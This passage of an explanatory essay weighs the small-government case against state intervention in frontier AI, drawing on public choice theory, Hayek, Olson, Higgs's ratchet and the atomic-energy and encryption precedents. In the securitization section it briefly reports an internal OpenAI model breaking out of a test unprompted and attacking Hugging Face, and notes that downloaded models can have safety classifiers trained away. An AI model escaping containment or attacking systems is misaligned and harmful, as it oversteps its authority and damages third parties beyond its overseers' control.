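# Government Intervention in Frontier AI: The Small-Government Case and Its Critics

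## The argument in outline and the ideas it rests on

The small-government case is the argument that governments should intervene little in frontier AI because intervention will usually work less well than relying on companies, courts and existing law. "Frontier AI" means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the few companies that build them, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Most supporters of the case are American conservatives and libertarians. They argue that officials know too little about the technology and have the wrong incentives, so their attempts to steer it go wrong in predictable ways. Some add that governments will intervene regardless, and that the practical task is therefore to limit the damage.

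The argument is much older than AI, but in 2026 it became an active dispute in Washington. In September, according to Hindustan Times' *The debate over AI has taken over Washington*, a researcher resigned from Anthropic and warned on television that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Democratic leaders in Congress called for urgent action. President Donald Trump called the risks a hoax, and Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, said that the US would lose the race to China if it regulated hastily and that the companies should police themselves. Until then, the states had done most of the lawmaking.

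### The premises

Set out step by step, the argument runs as follows.

1. Governments will shape frontier AI whatever anyone prefers.
2. Officials' incentives and knowledge differ from what good policy needs.
3. The resulting errors show most clearly in export controls (rules against sending listed items abroad, or sharing them with foreign nationals, without a government license) and in decisions about diffusion, the spread of AI beyond the companies and countries that first built it.
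4. Companies, courts and existing law would do better.

So intervention should be small, or at least tightly bounded.

Premise 1 is a prediction shared by people who disagree about nearly everything else. Dean Ball, a policy analyst with classical liberal views who joined OpenAI in June 2026, writes in Hyperdimensional's *Before Leviathan Wakes* that national-security agencies will obviously not ignore models that could be used as weapons for or against the United States.

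Premise 2 draws on public choice, the branch of economics that treats politicians and officials as people responding to incentives. It also draws on the economist Friedrich Hayek's point that no single authority can gather the scattered information needed to direct an economy. Dickinson's *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) applies both ideas to technology law. He argues that well-organized interests shape the rules and that legislators have to guess how a technology will develop before anybody knows.

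For premise 3, critics cite the AI Diffusion Rule and an order of June 2026. The rule set worldwide license requirements for AI chips in January 2025 and lasted four months. The order led Anthropic to withdraw its most powerful models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, from every customer, Lawfare reported. Export controls are convenient to study because the government acts on a known date with a stated aim, and foreign rivals respond in public. But they are a risky sample because they are where government error shows most clearly. Studying them will turn up many errors but reveal less about how officials would handle other rules, such as a duty to report accidents.

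Premise 4 needs the most filling in, because "existing law" can sound like a polite name for nothing. Dickinson's example is a self-driving car that swerves to avoid an obstacle that is not there. Nobody may be able to trace the crash to a particular human mistake, which is what an ordinary negligence claim requires. Courts still have several options:

- They can leave the loss where it falls, and let private insurance cover it.
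- They can impose strict liability, under which the manufacturer pays without proof of fault.
- They can presume carelessness when an accident is of a kind that normally happens only through carelessness, and make the defendant prove otherwise.
- They can adopt a standard that the legal scholar Mihailis Diamantis has proposed, which counts an AI system as reasonable if it causes less harm than the weighted average of all the humans and machines doing the same task.

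Dickinson does not choose among these. He argues that judges have long experience with problems of this type and don't need a new statute to start.

Liability works best for car crashes, where the injured party can find the defendant and the defendant can pay. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers and research organization, Ball mocked the idea that liability settles the matter when a terrorist uses AI to start a pandemic, saying one could look forward to suing Al-Qaeda. The two men reach different versions of the conclusion. Dickinson accepts premises 2 and 4 and recommends doing less. Ball accepts premises 1 and 2 but rejects premise 4 for catastrophic harms, and he recommends a state role with firm limits.

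### Why "no intervention" is hard to offer

If premise 1 is true, a critic of government cannot win the argument by showing that non-intervention would have been best, because nobody can choose it. In *A simple model of AI governance* (Marginal Revolution, 2026), the economist Tyler Cowen writes that he trusts private companies with strong AI more than he trusts the government under any administration. Yet he expects a federal government with no say over AI to "lunge and take over the whole thing." He therefore wants lasting forms of interference that do some good for safety and give officials some control, but not too much. Ball quotes the passage as the best statement of his own view.

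The argument's implications depend on how strong its prediction of government intervention is. Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, defend a weak version of it: a technology with large military uses will bring some government oversight, just as nobody would leave the private purchase of nuclear weapons to the market. One can accept that and still want very little regulation. Ball fears that a security establishment will try to monopolize advanced AI, and only this stronger forecast gives a skeptic of the state a reason to propose regulation before anyone demands it. But if the takeover were certain, no proposal would matter. Leicht, in *Locked Down*, calls his own position "optimistic fatalism". He thinks tighter state control is coming and that outsiders can only change its form at the margins.

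Others on the small-government side reject the premise that intervention is inevitable. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, treats state control as a proposal that Americans can turn down. Its paper *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* argues that every major information technology has prompted calls for political control, and that the internet flourished in the United States because policymakers left entrepreneurs free to experiment. That history is evidence against inevitability, though the early internet raised far fewer military concerns. Even this camp allows for some government action. The institute accepts broad-based taxes and rules that apply to every industry, and Londono, an analyst at the libertarian Cato Institute, writes that a light touch does not oblige the administration to do nothing.

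Premise 2 also poses a problem for limited intervention, because it applies to the people who would write and run a tightly bounded scheme as much as to anyone else in government. Anyone who argues that officials intervene badly, and should therefore intervene only a little, has to explain why limited intervention would go better or why it would stay limited.

### Market failure and government failure

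A market failure occurs when private decisions predictably produce a worse result than was available, for instance because others bear the cost. Ball imagines that Anthropic, which he values at $800 billion, releases a model that a criminal uses for a cyberattack doing $5 trillion of damage. Even if the victims took the whole company, they would recover only 16 percent of their losses. The other $4.2 trillion falls on people who had no part in the decision to release the model, so the company has too little reason to spend money on preventing the attack.

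A government failure occurs when officials' incentives or limited knowledge predictably lead the state to produce a worse result than an available alternative would have. Both definitions exclude bad luck, and under either one, showing that a policy leaves some people worse off is not enough to establish a failure. Some writers use a looser test. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) defines regulatory failure as any intervention that misses its stated objectives or does net harm. A rule can miss its stated objective and still do more good than harm, so more of the same interventions will count as failures under this test.

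Neither a market failure nor a government failure shows that the other institution would have done better. Munger and Keech (2015) illustrate this with an old parable about an emperor who judges a contest between two singers. After hearing only the first, he gives the prize to the second, assuming that she cannot be worse, though she may well be. Small-government writers use the story to criticize people who see a flawed market and call for government intervention, but it applies equally to people who see a flawed government and assume the market would do better.

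The two categories also overlap. *The anatomy of government failure* (2015), by the same two Duke University scholars, argues that the state causes much of what economists blame on markets, because it writes the rules that determine whether a market works. In Ball's example, Anthropic's shareholders can lose no more than their shares because a legislature enacted limited liability. One can accept this argument and still be unsure of the remedy, since that would also have to come from a legislature.

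### Three readings of "inherently poor"

People who call government action on AI inherently poor may mean any of three things, and evidence for one can be useless for another.

They may mean that policy is bad under present officials. Errors that begin and end with particular appointees would support this claim, while the same errors under very different administrations would weaken it. Trump gave it some support in September when he wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president, as The American Conservative's *Will Conservatives Constrain the Machines?* reported. Chip policy is more ambiguous evidence. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) contrasts President Joe Biden's attempt to restrict access to American chips with an "erratic" approach under Trump, who scrapped Biden's rule and then relaxed controls on some advanced chips.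 Some readers will blame Trump for the reversal. Others will answer that elections regularly produce such reversals, and that allies planning their own chip industries suffer from this one whichever policy was right. If the fault lies with present officials, the natural remedy is to replace them, and nothing follows about the proper size of government.

Cowen makes a broader claim, that policy is bad under any government we know. Supporting it would take evidence of similar failures across parties, countries and decades, with a common cause. Dickinson offers a long history of lawmaking driven by alarm, from the printing press through elevators and comic books to deepfakes. The R Street Institute cites the Civil Aeronautics Board, which set American airline routes and fares. Alfred Kahn, the economist President Jimmy Carter put in charge of it, concluded that the airlines had captured the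 board so thoroughly that only abolishing it would help consumers. These failures are real, but estimating how often technology laws fail would also require counting the ones that worked, including the dull ones nobody writes about. The airline case also partly undercuts the claim, because a Democratic administration and Congress recognized the error and dismantled the board.

The claim that matters for policy is the comparative one, that government action is worse than the available alternative. In a 1969 passage reprinted in the Fraser Institute's *The Nirvana Approach* (2023), the economist Harold Demsetz complained that much policy economics compares an existing, imperfect institution with an ideal, when the real choice is between imperfect institutions that could exist. Evidence for the comparative claim would show that companies and courts achieved similar safety to government on the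 same problem at lower cost. A disaster that companies could foresee, had little reason to prevent and could never pay for would count heavily against the claim.

Winter and Bullock come close to a direct comparison of intervention and restraint, judging that Washington's hands-off treatment of the early internet has aged better than its 1992 statute on home taping, which the personal computer soon made mostly obsolete. But home taping raised no fear of mass death, and their own example of nuclear weapons favors government control. Bad government control of something dangerous can still be better than no control. So the broader claim, even if true of every government in history, does not by itself establish that government should do less.

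### Forms of intervention

"Intervention" covers measures of very different weight, and an argument against one may not touch the next.

- Disclosure duties make developers publish or report information. California's SB 53, which Fortune's *Congress needs an AI framework now* (2026) summarizes, requires safety disclosures and incident reports and protects whistleblowers.
- Testing gives officials or outside experts a look at a model. An executive order of June 2, 2026 asks companies for up to thirty days' access to their most advanced models before release, and disclaims any mandatory license, according to the Al Habtoor Research Centre.
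- Licensing forbids release without approval. The conservative group Humans First asked Trump for such a rule for dangerous frontier models, in a letter that SAN's *Conservative group pushes Trump to ditch Big Tech over AI concerns* describes. "De facto licensing" means that companies wait for official approval although no statute requires it.
- Liability makes a company pay after harm occurs. In *Huang v. Tesla*, one of Dickinson's cases, the plaintiffs blamed a defective design after a Tesla on autopilot steered into a highway barrier and the driver died.
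- Export controls restrict what may go abroad. The leading example is the set of US limits on advanced AI chips, which Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* classes as modest, since countries routinely restrict exports of sensitive goods.
- Purchasing pressure uses the government's position as a customer. The US Department of War wanted to deploy Anthropic's Claude models for "all lawful use," as the Hoover Institution recounts, while the company wanted limits in its contract.
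- State ownership gives the government shares or outright control. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a 50 percent federal stake in the top American AI companies, a plan that R Street Institute's *The Siren Song of the Golden Share* opposes.

People who agree that government should stay small can still disagree about liability, including whether a large jury verdict counts as government intervention. Dickinson regards tort law as the alternative to intervention. Ball especially dislikes judges and juries second-guessing the design of algorithms, and he thinks existing law is often terrible.

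### The outlooks behind the argument

Libertarians such as Huddleston and DeHaven (2026), of the Cato Institute, reject any presumption that a new technology needs new government control. Classical liberals also prefer markets but accept that defense and a stable legal order require a state. Traditional conservatives distrust rapid, radical change from any source, so a company that remakes society can alarm them as much as a government agency that does the same. Populists fear the power of the technology companies above all. Steve Bannon, the former White House strategist, warns in Mint's *MAGA is divided over the promise and perils of AI* of a "techno-feudalism" that would turn ordinary Americans into "digital serfs." National-security hawks see frontier models as strategic weapons and want the state to decide who gets them.

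The case for state oversight starts from the kind of example Ball gives: when the worst harms fall on outsiders and exceed what any company could pay, neither competition nor a later lawsuit gives enough protection. Supporters add that markets have always depended on rules. The Washington Examiner's *Trusting the market on AI isn’t conservative. It’s dangerous* makes a conservative version of the case, citing antitrust and consumer protection law and calling for clear duties of transparency and accountability. Beier and MacCarthy (2026), in *Congress must pass a new federal law on AI governance*, argue that only swift federal legislation can restore public trust in AI. Schneier on Security's *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026) goes much further, proposing to turn the leading companies into democratically controlled national laboratories if they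 fail financially. Winter and Bullock answer the small-government case most directly. They grant that governments have been terrible at predicting technology, and they oppose heavy rules for now. But they argue that hiring experts, setting up secure testing and drafting flexible legal powers takes years, and that a government unprepared for a crisis will probably regulate harshly and badly.

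## Whether governments will take a hand in frontier AI in any case

People have made the forecast in premise 1 with great confidence for some time. In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, said in an interview quoted in *Control Plane* that "there is no world in which the government isn't involved." The fullest recent statement of the forecast is *Locked Down*, an August 2026 essay by Leicht, who writes on AI policy. He predicts "securitization" in the United States, meaning that decisions about who may build, sell and use frontier models will pass from companies and civilian officials to national-security agencies.

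### The steps of the argument

Leicht begins with the state's monopoly on force. Early nation states disarmed the warlords and aristocrats who could challenge them. Later states kept the monopoly by taking over each powerful new technology, including tanks, missiles and supercomputers. Any state that is strong enough will therefore resist a technology that lets private people do violence on a large scale.

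Frontier models now look like such a technology. As Ball recounts in *No to laissez-faire on AI, yes to a light touch*, Anthropic announced in spring 2026 that its Mythos model was too dangerous for general release, because it could disable software that power plants, banks and armed forces rely on. The Treasury Secretary and the chair of the Federal Reserve called an urgent meeting with bank leaders. Leicht adds that an internal OpenAI model broke out of a test without being told to and attacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. He expects biological dangers to follow and similar abilities to reach free models that run on ordinary computers.

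Governments also have the power to control AI. According to Leicht, the printing press spread because no political authority of the time was strong enough to stop it. Modern states are far stronger, and frontier developers depend on chips, data centers, official goodwill and investors who are easily unnerved. The June order against Anthropic showed how much the government can already do. Public access to Fable 5 returned only after 18 days, according to *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026). The government in turn needs the companies for its strategic lead and a strong stock market. Leicht thinks this mutual dependence will lead companies to accept a great deal of control.

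The last step is that politicians, once alarmed, prefer companies to ask permission beforehand rather than forgiveness afterward. Companies can offer only probabilistic assurances, such as that few users will get around the safeguards or that a thief would need time to copy the model. Leicht doubts that these will satisfy an intelligence official. Models that anyone can download are even harder to defend. The administration accepted Fable 5 partly because of classifiers that detect and block dangerous requests, but someone who downloads a model can remove its safeguards with further training.

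Events in 2026 fit this last step only in part. *The Next Mythos Moments* (Leicht and Phillips-Robins 2026) describes how companies with early access to Mythos warned that it could undermine critical infrastructure, and how officials then showed interest in controls. But people aligned with Silicon Valley pushed back, so alarm was not the only pressure on the White House. Leicht replies that such resistance only makes the intervention smaller. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, fought the original version of Executive Order 14409, on early government access to models, and won a short delay and a shorter review period.

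### Whether control would last

Leicht also argues that the state could keep control once it had taken it. Normally a technology gets cheaper and imitators catch up, and owning the technology, as with a printing press, doesn't help anyone stop them. But a government that held the most capable AI could use it to watch for developers who were catching up, move further ahead of them, and monitor the production and use of advanced chips.

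This is the most speculative part of the essay. Leicht infers it from how powerful he expects the systems to become, and no government has yet shown that it works. According to Business Standard's *AI export curbs blur the line between security and mercantilism*, even ordinary restrictions by Washington succeed only if the companies comply, the technology does not leak, and nobody replicates it. The last condition depends heavily on China. Washington can watch American data centers, but it has no such access to a Chinese laboratory that publishes its models. Control would be easier to sustain if Beijing also restricted its developers, and China's Ministry of Commerce has reportedly met with technology companies to consider banning exports of their best models.

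### Higgs's ratchet

Leicht expects controls to accumulate through a series of shocks. Officials overreach, critics force them to retreat partway, and some of the new powers remain in law. This resembles the ratchet effect, the economist Robert Higgs's explanation for the growth of American government. In his account, government expands suddenly in a crisis such as a war or depression and shrinks when the crisis passes, but does not return to its old path.

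His model, which the Independent Institute reprints, has five stages: normal growth, sudden expansion, a plateau, retrenchment, and normal growth again from a higher level. In an article for Econlib, an economics website, he distinguishes the size of government, usually measured by spending, from its scope (how many matters it tries to control) and its power (how effectively it can coerce). The distinction matters here because letting an official delay an AI model's release increases the government's power while adding almost nothing to its spending.

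Cowen raised a serious objection in a passage quoted by Econlib (2014). Sweden stayed out of both world wars and had a fairly mild depression in the 1930s, yet it built one of the largest governments in the developed world. The spending figures in Higgs's own article support Cowen's objection. A crisis can enlarge a government, but governments can also grow enormously without one. Between 1913 and 1920, British government spending rose from 12.7 to 26.2 percent of national output while Swedish spending barely moved, from 10.4 to 10.9 percent, which looks like a wartime ratchet. But between 1960 and 1980, Swedish spending rose from 31.0 to 60.1 percent, far above Britain's 43.0, and no war explains that increase.

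Higgs replies, in the Independent Institute's *Underappreciated Aspects of the Ratchet Effect*, that spending figures leave out the most important effects of emergencies. He argues that emergencies also leave behind institutions, beliefs and networks of officials who shape policy for decades. This is plausible, and it fits AI better than a theory about budgets does. But it also makes the theory harder to test, because a determined observer can find some belief or institution that outlasted any given crisis.

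### Atomic energy

The clearest precedent for a lasting state takeover is U.S. Congress' *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* (1946), passed a year after the bombing of Hiroshima. It created a five-member Atomic Energy Commission with sweeping powers:

- The commission owned every plant able to make enough fissionable material (chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium) for a bomb within a reasonable time.
- It also owned all the fissionable material in the country, including any that a private laboratory lawfully produced, though it had to pay compensation.
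- Nobody could use atomic energy commercially without a license, and the commission could issue none until it had reported to the president on that kind of use and Congress had had ninety days to consider the report.
- "Restricted data" covered all information on making atomic weapons, producing fissionable material or using it for power, unless the commission judged it safe to publish. Disclosing such data with intent to injure the United States could carry the death penalty.

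Congress did all this while admitting that nobody could yet determine what civilian atomic energy would do to society. The later history fits Higgs's model well. The government eventually gave up its monopoly on ownership, but building or running a nuclear facility still requires a federal license, as the Environmental Law Reporter's *Atomic Energy Act (including the Price-Anderson Act)* explains. The economists Coyne and Hall use the ratchet to explain both the growth of the American nuclear arsenal and its later reduction. They also stress that ideology restrained the government from using the weapons again.

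Atomic energy is a seriously flawed precedent for AI because it began as a government project. The 1946 act mainly transferred the Army's wartime plants and materials to a civilian commission. Congress had to decide whether to give up something the government already held, whereas with AI it would have to take control of an existing private industry.

### The fight over encryption

In the other precedent the state largely gave way. Cryptography, the technique of making messages unreadable to outsiders, was almost entirely military until the 1970s, when IBM and a few academics brought it into the open. Officials first sought the kind of legal control that the government claimed over atomic secrets, and failed. Then they discovered that export controls would do much of the work, according to Diffie and Landau (2000), in *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st*. The typical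 American computer company made more than half its sales abroad and did not want to build two versions of each product. A rule against exporting strong encryption therefore kept it out of products sold at home too. (Diffie helped invent modern cryptography, and both authors worked for Sun Microsystems, part of the industry that wanted looser rules.)

Officials loosened the encryption export rules in stages. In 1992 they agreed to easier export of some systems with keys of up to 40 bits, which a personal computer could break in about a month. Each added bit doubles the work of breaking a well-designed system, so the 56-bit keys they freed for export in 1998 were 2<sup>16</sup>, or about 65,000, times as hard to break. By then customers wanted 128-bit keys. The government had also promoted Clipper, a standard that gave it a trap door into encrypted messages, but few adopted it. In September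 1999, with a bill to loosen the rules heading for the House floor, Vice President Al Gore announced that key length would no longer be a major test for export.

Diffie and Landau give several reasons for the surrender. The internet created a demand for encryption that officials could not ignore. Loose groups of programmers around the world shared their code freely, so there was often no manufacturer to regulate. When MIT Press printed the code of the encryption program PGP as a book, in type that a computer could easily scan, the government did not try to stop it. The armed forces wanted cheap commercial products with good security, which companies would not build unless they could also export them. New America's *Lessons From the Crypto Wars* adds a political cause, a long campaign by industry, privacy advocates and technologists from across the political spectrum.

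This history counts against the simple view that government power grows and never shrinks. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, one senator called for new controls on encryption. Neither the Bush administration nor anyone else in Congress joined him, and he dropped the idea within weeks. Even after the worst attack on American soil in sixty years, the government did not take back a power it had given up less than two years before.

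Still, the defeat was slow and incomplete. Diffie and Landau judge that the controls worked for forty of their fifty years. Even the rules of 2000 kept a one-time government review of retail products and tighter limits on sales to foreign governments. Officials also won a related fight outright in 1994, when Congress let the government require telecommunications carriers to build wiretapping into their networks. Carriers have fixed equipment and known owners, and in that respect a company with data centers is more like a carrier than like the programmer who wrote PGP.

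### Which precedent AI resembles

| | Atomic energy, 1946 | Encryption, 1990s | Frontier AI, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who built it | A wartime government project | Companies, academics and hobbyists | Private companies |
| What a state can physically control | Fissionable material and the plants that make it | Very little once the code is public | Chips and data centers, but not copies of published models |
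| Civilian demand | Mostly a prospect | Electronic commerce and the software industry | Businesses throughout the economy |

Training a frontier model is more like enriching uranium than writing PGP, because it takes large facilities that inspectors can find. But a finished model is a file that anyone can copy once its developer publishes it, and the government then faces the same problem it had with encryption. How long control could last therefore depends partly on how soon published models match the abilities that frightened officials. Leicht expects published models to reach that level unless the government intervenes.

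Commercially, AI looks more like encryption. *Soft Nationalization*, which also predicts growing federal control, calls a new Manhattan Project unrealistic for an industry with more than $1 trillion in private funding and tens of thousands of participants. The military again wants to buy commercial products, and this is behind the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic.

The politics may favor the state more than they did in the 1990s. Leicht points out that Anthropic, which he considers the leading developer, takes security risks seriously and is less inclined to resist than another company would be in its position. Many of the libertarians who most oppose state control also dislike Anthropic. The alliance that defeated the encryption controls would therefore be hard to rebuild.

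### What the forecast does not establish

Even a correct forecast would not justify the intervention. One can expect a bad tax to pass and still vote against it. Leicht separates predicting intervention from approving of it, and says he would tolerate considerably more misuse if more of the world could then share in the technology. Others move quickly from prediction to approval, and the language of security makes that easy. In *A Warning for Frontier AI Model Governance*, Kristoffersen (2026) cautions that "cybersecurity" can become a substitute for reasoning about hard policy choices. A real security problem is a reason for some response, but officials still have to show that the benefits of theirs outweigh its drawbacks.

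The forecast may also help to bring about what it predicts. Leicht made this argument himself in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy of AI Securitisation* in March 2025, when he thought state control was far from certain. The companies were earning money from consumers, private investors were paying for the research, and the technology right in Trump's coalition wanted the government to keep out. Computers and the internet had become vital to national power without security agencies taking them over. Many people still called a takeover of AI inevitable, and Leicht noted that several of them stood to gain. Leading developers could use close ties with the government to keep out new competitors. Defense contractors wanted the contracts, and safety advocates hoped that Republicans would accept rules for a strategic asset that they would reject for a consumer product. Everyone else would then adapt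 their plans to the expected policy and so help to produce it. Leicht concluded that anyone who opposed the change should stop calling it inevitable.

By August 2026 he was calling it inevitable. He had acknowledged in 2025 that an outside shock could overcome the obstacles, and Mythos was such a shock. Some observers doubted that the model was as dangerous as Anthropic claimed, but the danger was probably real, since Ball reports that JPMorgan Chase, Apple and Microsoft took it seriously enough to join the effort to repair vulnerable software.

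Yet the government's influence clearly depends in part on what developers expect. In *Locked Down*, developers hold back new models although no law requires it, because they fear what the administration would do if they went ahead. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026) uses the phrase "de facto licensing" for the framework that followed, which the White House had still not published in mid-October. Such an informal system rests largely on what companies believe will happen to them if they don't comply. If several large developers refused to wait, the government would have to find legal authority to stop them or back down.

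The forecast also leaves open what form intervention will take. The Atomic Energy Commission's ownership of all plutonium and the thirty-day review of encryption products both count as intervention. In a spring 2026 article, Ball accepts that Mythos makes pure laissez-faire unlikely to work, but he opposes nationalization, partly because foreign nationals make up as much as half of the research staff at frontier companies and a government project might be unable to employ them. He also rejects a licensing agency modeled on the Food and Drug Administration, because no single body could cover every risk of such a general technology. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* suggests that the administration's swing from hands-off policy to sudden lockdown is further evidence of the need for a stable regulatory system. A skeptic can conclude from the same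 swing that officials should have fewer powers.

Premise 1 therefore holds in its weak form, since the federal government is already involved to some degree. Its strong form, a lasting monopoly for the security agencies, is doubtful because the government would have to keep control of copies and foreign rivals, and the encryption fight shows how it can fail at both.

### The case for welcoming control

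Some people who fear a catastrophe from AI expect government control and think it might make the world safer. Each independent frontier developer adds another chance that someone will release a powerful system recklessly or use it maliciously. A government could reduce the number of developers, and it might be more patient than companies competing for customers. The United States and the Soviet Union cooperated to limit the spread of nuclear weapons even though they were enemies. People with this view can accept premise 1, and even agree that officials are often incompetent, and still want a larger state role.

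Their argument depends on the risk from each developer not rising too much as the number of developers falls. Suppose, for illustration, that ten developers each have an independent 2 percent chance of causing a disaster. The chance of at least one disaster is 1 − 0.98<sup>10</sup>, or about 18 percent. With only two developers, it falls to about 4 percent. But if government control turned commercial competition into a military race, and the risk from each of the two rose to 10 percent, the total would be 19 percent, slightly higher than with ten developers.

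Leicht gave that danger as a reason for caution in 2025, and the people who welcome control generally concede both that danger and the risk of putting enormous power in the wrong hands. In *Locked Down*, Leicht adds that secrecy could remove a check that already works. After the Hugging Face attack, two independent research groups, Redwood Research and METR, took on the investigation into what had gone wrong at OpenAI. If an intelligence agency had investigated instead, outsiders might never have learned whether it found the fault.

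## What officials know and what they are rewarded for

Premise 2 combines a claim about what officials know with a claim about their incentives, and the two problems need different remedies. Hiring experts can reduce ignorance, but it doesn't change the consequences an official faces for signing an approval.

### What an authority can know

*The Use of Knowledge in Society* (Hayek, 1945) argues against central planning, the direction of a whole economy by one authority. Someone who knew every resource, technique and preference in a society could work out the best use of its resources by logic alone, but that knowledge is scattered among many people. Much of it consists of everyday facts. A shipper knows which steamers will sail half empty, and a manager knows which machine is idle. These facts go out of date quickly, and officials can't collect them as statistics because statistics lump together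 things that differ in place and quality.

Prices solve part of the problem. If tin becomes scarce, its price rises and tens of thousands of people use less of it. They don't need to know whether a mine has closed or somebody has found a new use for the metal.

For AI, the argument is strongest against rules about how people may use it. No agency knows what a small clinic or a machine shop will find a model useful for, and often the clinic doesn't know until it has tried. A Cato Institute paper on state AI laws adds that the long-run harm of a bad rule is that some products never appear. Officials can count complaints about a harmful product, but they have no list of the useful products that nobody built.

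The argument is weaker for tests of dangerous abilities. Hayek conceded that a body of well-chosen experts may be best placed to command scientific knowledge, although somebody still has to choose them. Whether a model can help to make a pathogen is largely a scientific question, and a few companies and specialists hold most of the evidence. Prices are also little help here, since putting strangers at risk has no market price. Hayek defended markets as competition among many separate planners, and he described handing the planning to organized industries as a halfway house that few people like when they see it. His essay therefore gives less support to an industry with a handful of leading developers than to a market with thousands of firms.

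Regulators need to know some things that nobody knows yet. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, gives the example of rules that cover only models above a fixed threshold, such as an amount of computing power used in training. Developers then introduced reasoning models, which gain much of their ability from further training after the main run. Many of the thresholds would have missed these models, although they were plainly at the frontier. Forecasting is hard for experts of every kind. Winter and Bullock point out that the International Energy Agency spent over a decade predicting that solar power would level off or decline, while the industry grew by roughly 25 percent a year. AI companies make bad forecasts too, but they can change their plans in a week, whereas a legislature has to amend a statute.

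### How small groups beat large ones

Olson (1965), in *The Logic of Collective Action*, explained how a small minority can get its way in a democracy at the expense of millions. He argued that a rational, self-interested member of a large group leaves the work of promoting its common interest to others, because he gets the benefit whether or not he helps and his own help makes almost no difference. Many scholars had assumed that people with a common interest would act together to promote it.

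Suppose a rule costs each of 300 million people $10 and gives one industry $1 billion. The public loses $3 billion, so the country as a whole is $2 billion worse off. If the industry has 20 equal firms, each gains $50 million. Lobbying that raises the rule's chance of passing by ten percentage points is worth $5 million to the firm that pays for it. A citizen whose letter raised the chance of defeat by one in a million would gain, on average, a thousandth of a cent. The letter would cost far more than that to write, and most citizens will never hear of the rule.

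Small groups have a milder form of the same problem. The lobbying in this example is worth $100 million to the industry, but no firm acting alone would pay more than $5 million for it, because the other 19 firms get most of the benefit. Olson (2008), in *collective action*, calls this reasoning a general statement of the logic of market failure. The same reasoning explains why voluntary payments will not supply national defense or clean air, so anyone who uses it against regulators also accepts one of the main arguments for having a government.

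Large groups can organize if they offer members something that outsiders cannot get, which Olson called a selective incentive. American farmers joined the Farm Bureau partly because members got priority with the county agent, an adviser paid partly by the government. Associations of doctors and lawyers offer publications, referrals and insurance, and some can make membership a condition of practice.

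Ball expects much of the pressure on a central AI regulator to come from professions that AI threatens, including law, medicine, finance and teaching. They might, for instance, ask for a rule that a licensed human review any AI work that competes with their own, and Ball cites a Nevada bill as an example. The clients who would have paid less without such a rule are numerous but unorganized. Ball thinks technology companies have seldom lobbied for rules to shut out competitors in recent decades, though the AI industry itself could still capture the regulator.

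Olson also argued that small groups are powerful on narrow matters that only they follow closely, but weaker on questions that divide the whole country. People who borrow his theory often leave out this limit. American industries won tariffs and tax loopholes, but business as a whole failed to stop the growth of welfare legislation and progressive taxation. The theory should therefore predict the technical clauses of an AI statute better than whether Congress passes one.

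### Officials as ordinary people

In *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock set out to analyze collective choices much as economists analyze markets. Their chapter *Politics and the Economic Nexus* opens with a delegate's remark to the Federal Convention of 1787: "I do not, gentlemen, trust you." Economists had usually assumed that buyers and sellers pursue their own interests, while treating the government as if it pursued the public's.

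The foreword to Buchanan's *Politics as Public Choice* explains that the people in government are the same people who buy and sell in markets, and that only the constraints on them may differ. Their self-interest covers more than money, since an official may also want a promotion, a larger budget, a quiet life, or success for a cause she believes in.

Buchanan claimed in 1979 that public choice offers a "theory of government failure" fully comparable to the theory of market failure (quoted in Cafe Hayek's *Bonus Quotation of the Day*, 2017). He summed up the approach as "politics without romance," but told Steelman in a 2004 interview for the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond that the phrase was incomplete. A 2026 Econlib essay likewise warns that public choice becomes "an empty cynicism" if it is only the observation that politicians have private interests. Its value lies in showing how a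 particular rule leads people with ordinary motives to make good or bad decisions.

Elections are one such rule. According to an NDSU essay on Buchanan, politicians may have other goals, but they have an incentive to give up any that threaten their re-election. This shortens the period they care about, which leads to too little prevention. Suppose a safety program costs money now and would prevent a disaster that has a 2 percent chance of happening each year. Without the program, the chance of the disaster happening within a U.S. House member's two-year term is only about 4 percent, compared with about 33 percent over twenty years. Most members who funded the program would face voters having spent money without averting a disaster, and even a success would be hard to show, because nothing would have happened.

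### Why refusing can be safer than approving

An official who must approve a product before its release has a reason to err in the opposite direction. Let *p* be the chance that the release leads to disaster, *B* the blame the official would then suffer, and *g* the small credit for approving something useful. An official who cares only about blame and credit approves if

*p·B* < (1 − *p*)·*g*

Let *H* be the harm that the disaster would do to everyone and *V* the benefit if all goes well. Society should approve if

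*p·H* < (1 − *p*)·*V*

Rearranging these conditions gives the highest risk each would accept, which is *g*/(*g* + *B*) for the official and *V*/(*V* + *H*) for society. The two are equal only if the ratio of blame to credit equals the ratio of harm to benefit.

Suppose a model has a 1 percent chance of causing $20 billion of harm and a 99 percent chance of producing $1 billion of benefit. The expected harm is $200 million and the expected benefit is $990 million, so society should approve. But suppose the blame for a disaster would weigh a thousand times as heavily on the official as the credit for a success. Counting the credit as 1, the expected blame is 10 and the expected credit is 0.99, so the official refuses. With these stakes, society should accept any risk of disaster below about 4.8 percent, but the official accepts only risks below about 0.1 percent and will wrongly turn down every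 release in between.

The same formula can also make the official too lax, a case that small-government writers usually leave out. However large the disaster, an official can lose little more than a job and a reputation. If the possible harm rises to $5 trillion, the size of the cyberattack in Ball's earlier example, and everything else stays the same, society should refuse any risk above 0.02 percent, but the official still accepts risks up to 0.1 percent. For the worst disasters, then, the official's limited blame creates a problem similar to shareholders' limited liability.

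The derivation also assumes that the official faces no penalty for refusing. That is usually close to true when the people who would have benefited don't know who they are. If they do know and complain, the blame for refusing something useful gives the official a reason to approve. In the $20 billion case, blame of 20 for a mistaken refusal would be enough to make the official approve.

### Drug approval after 1962

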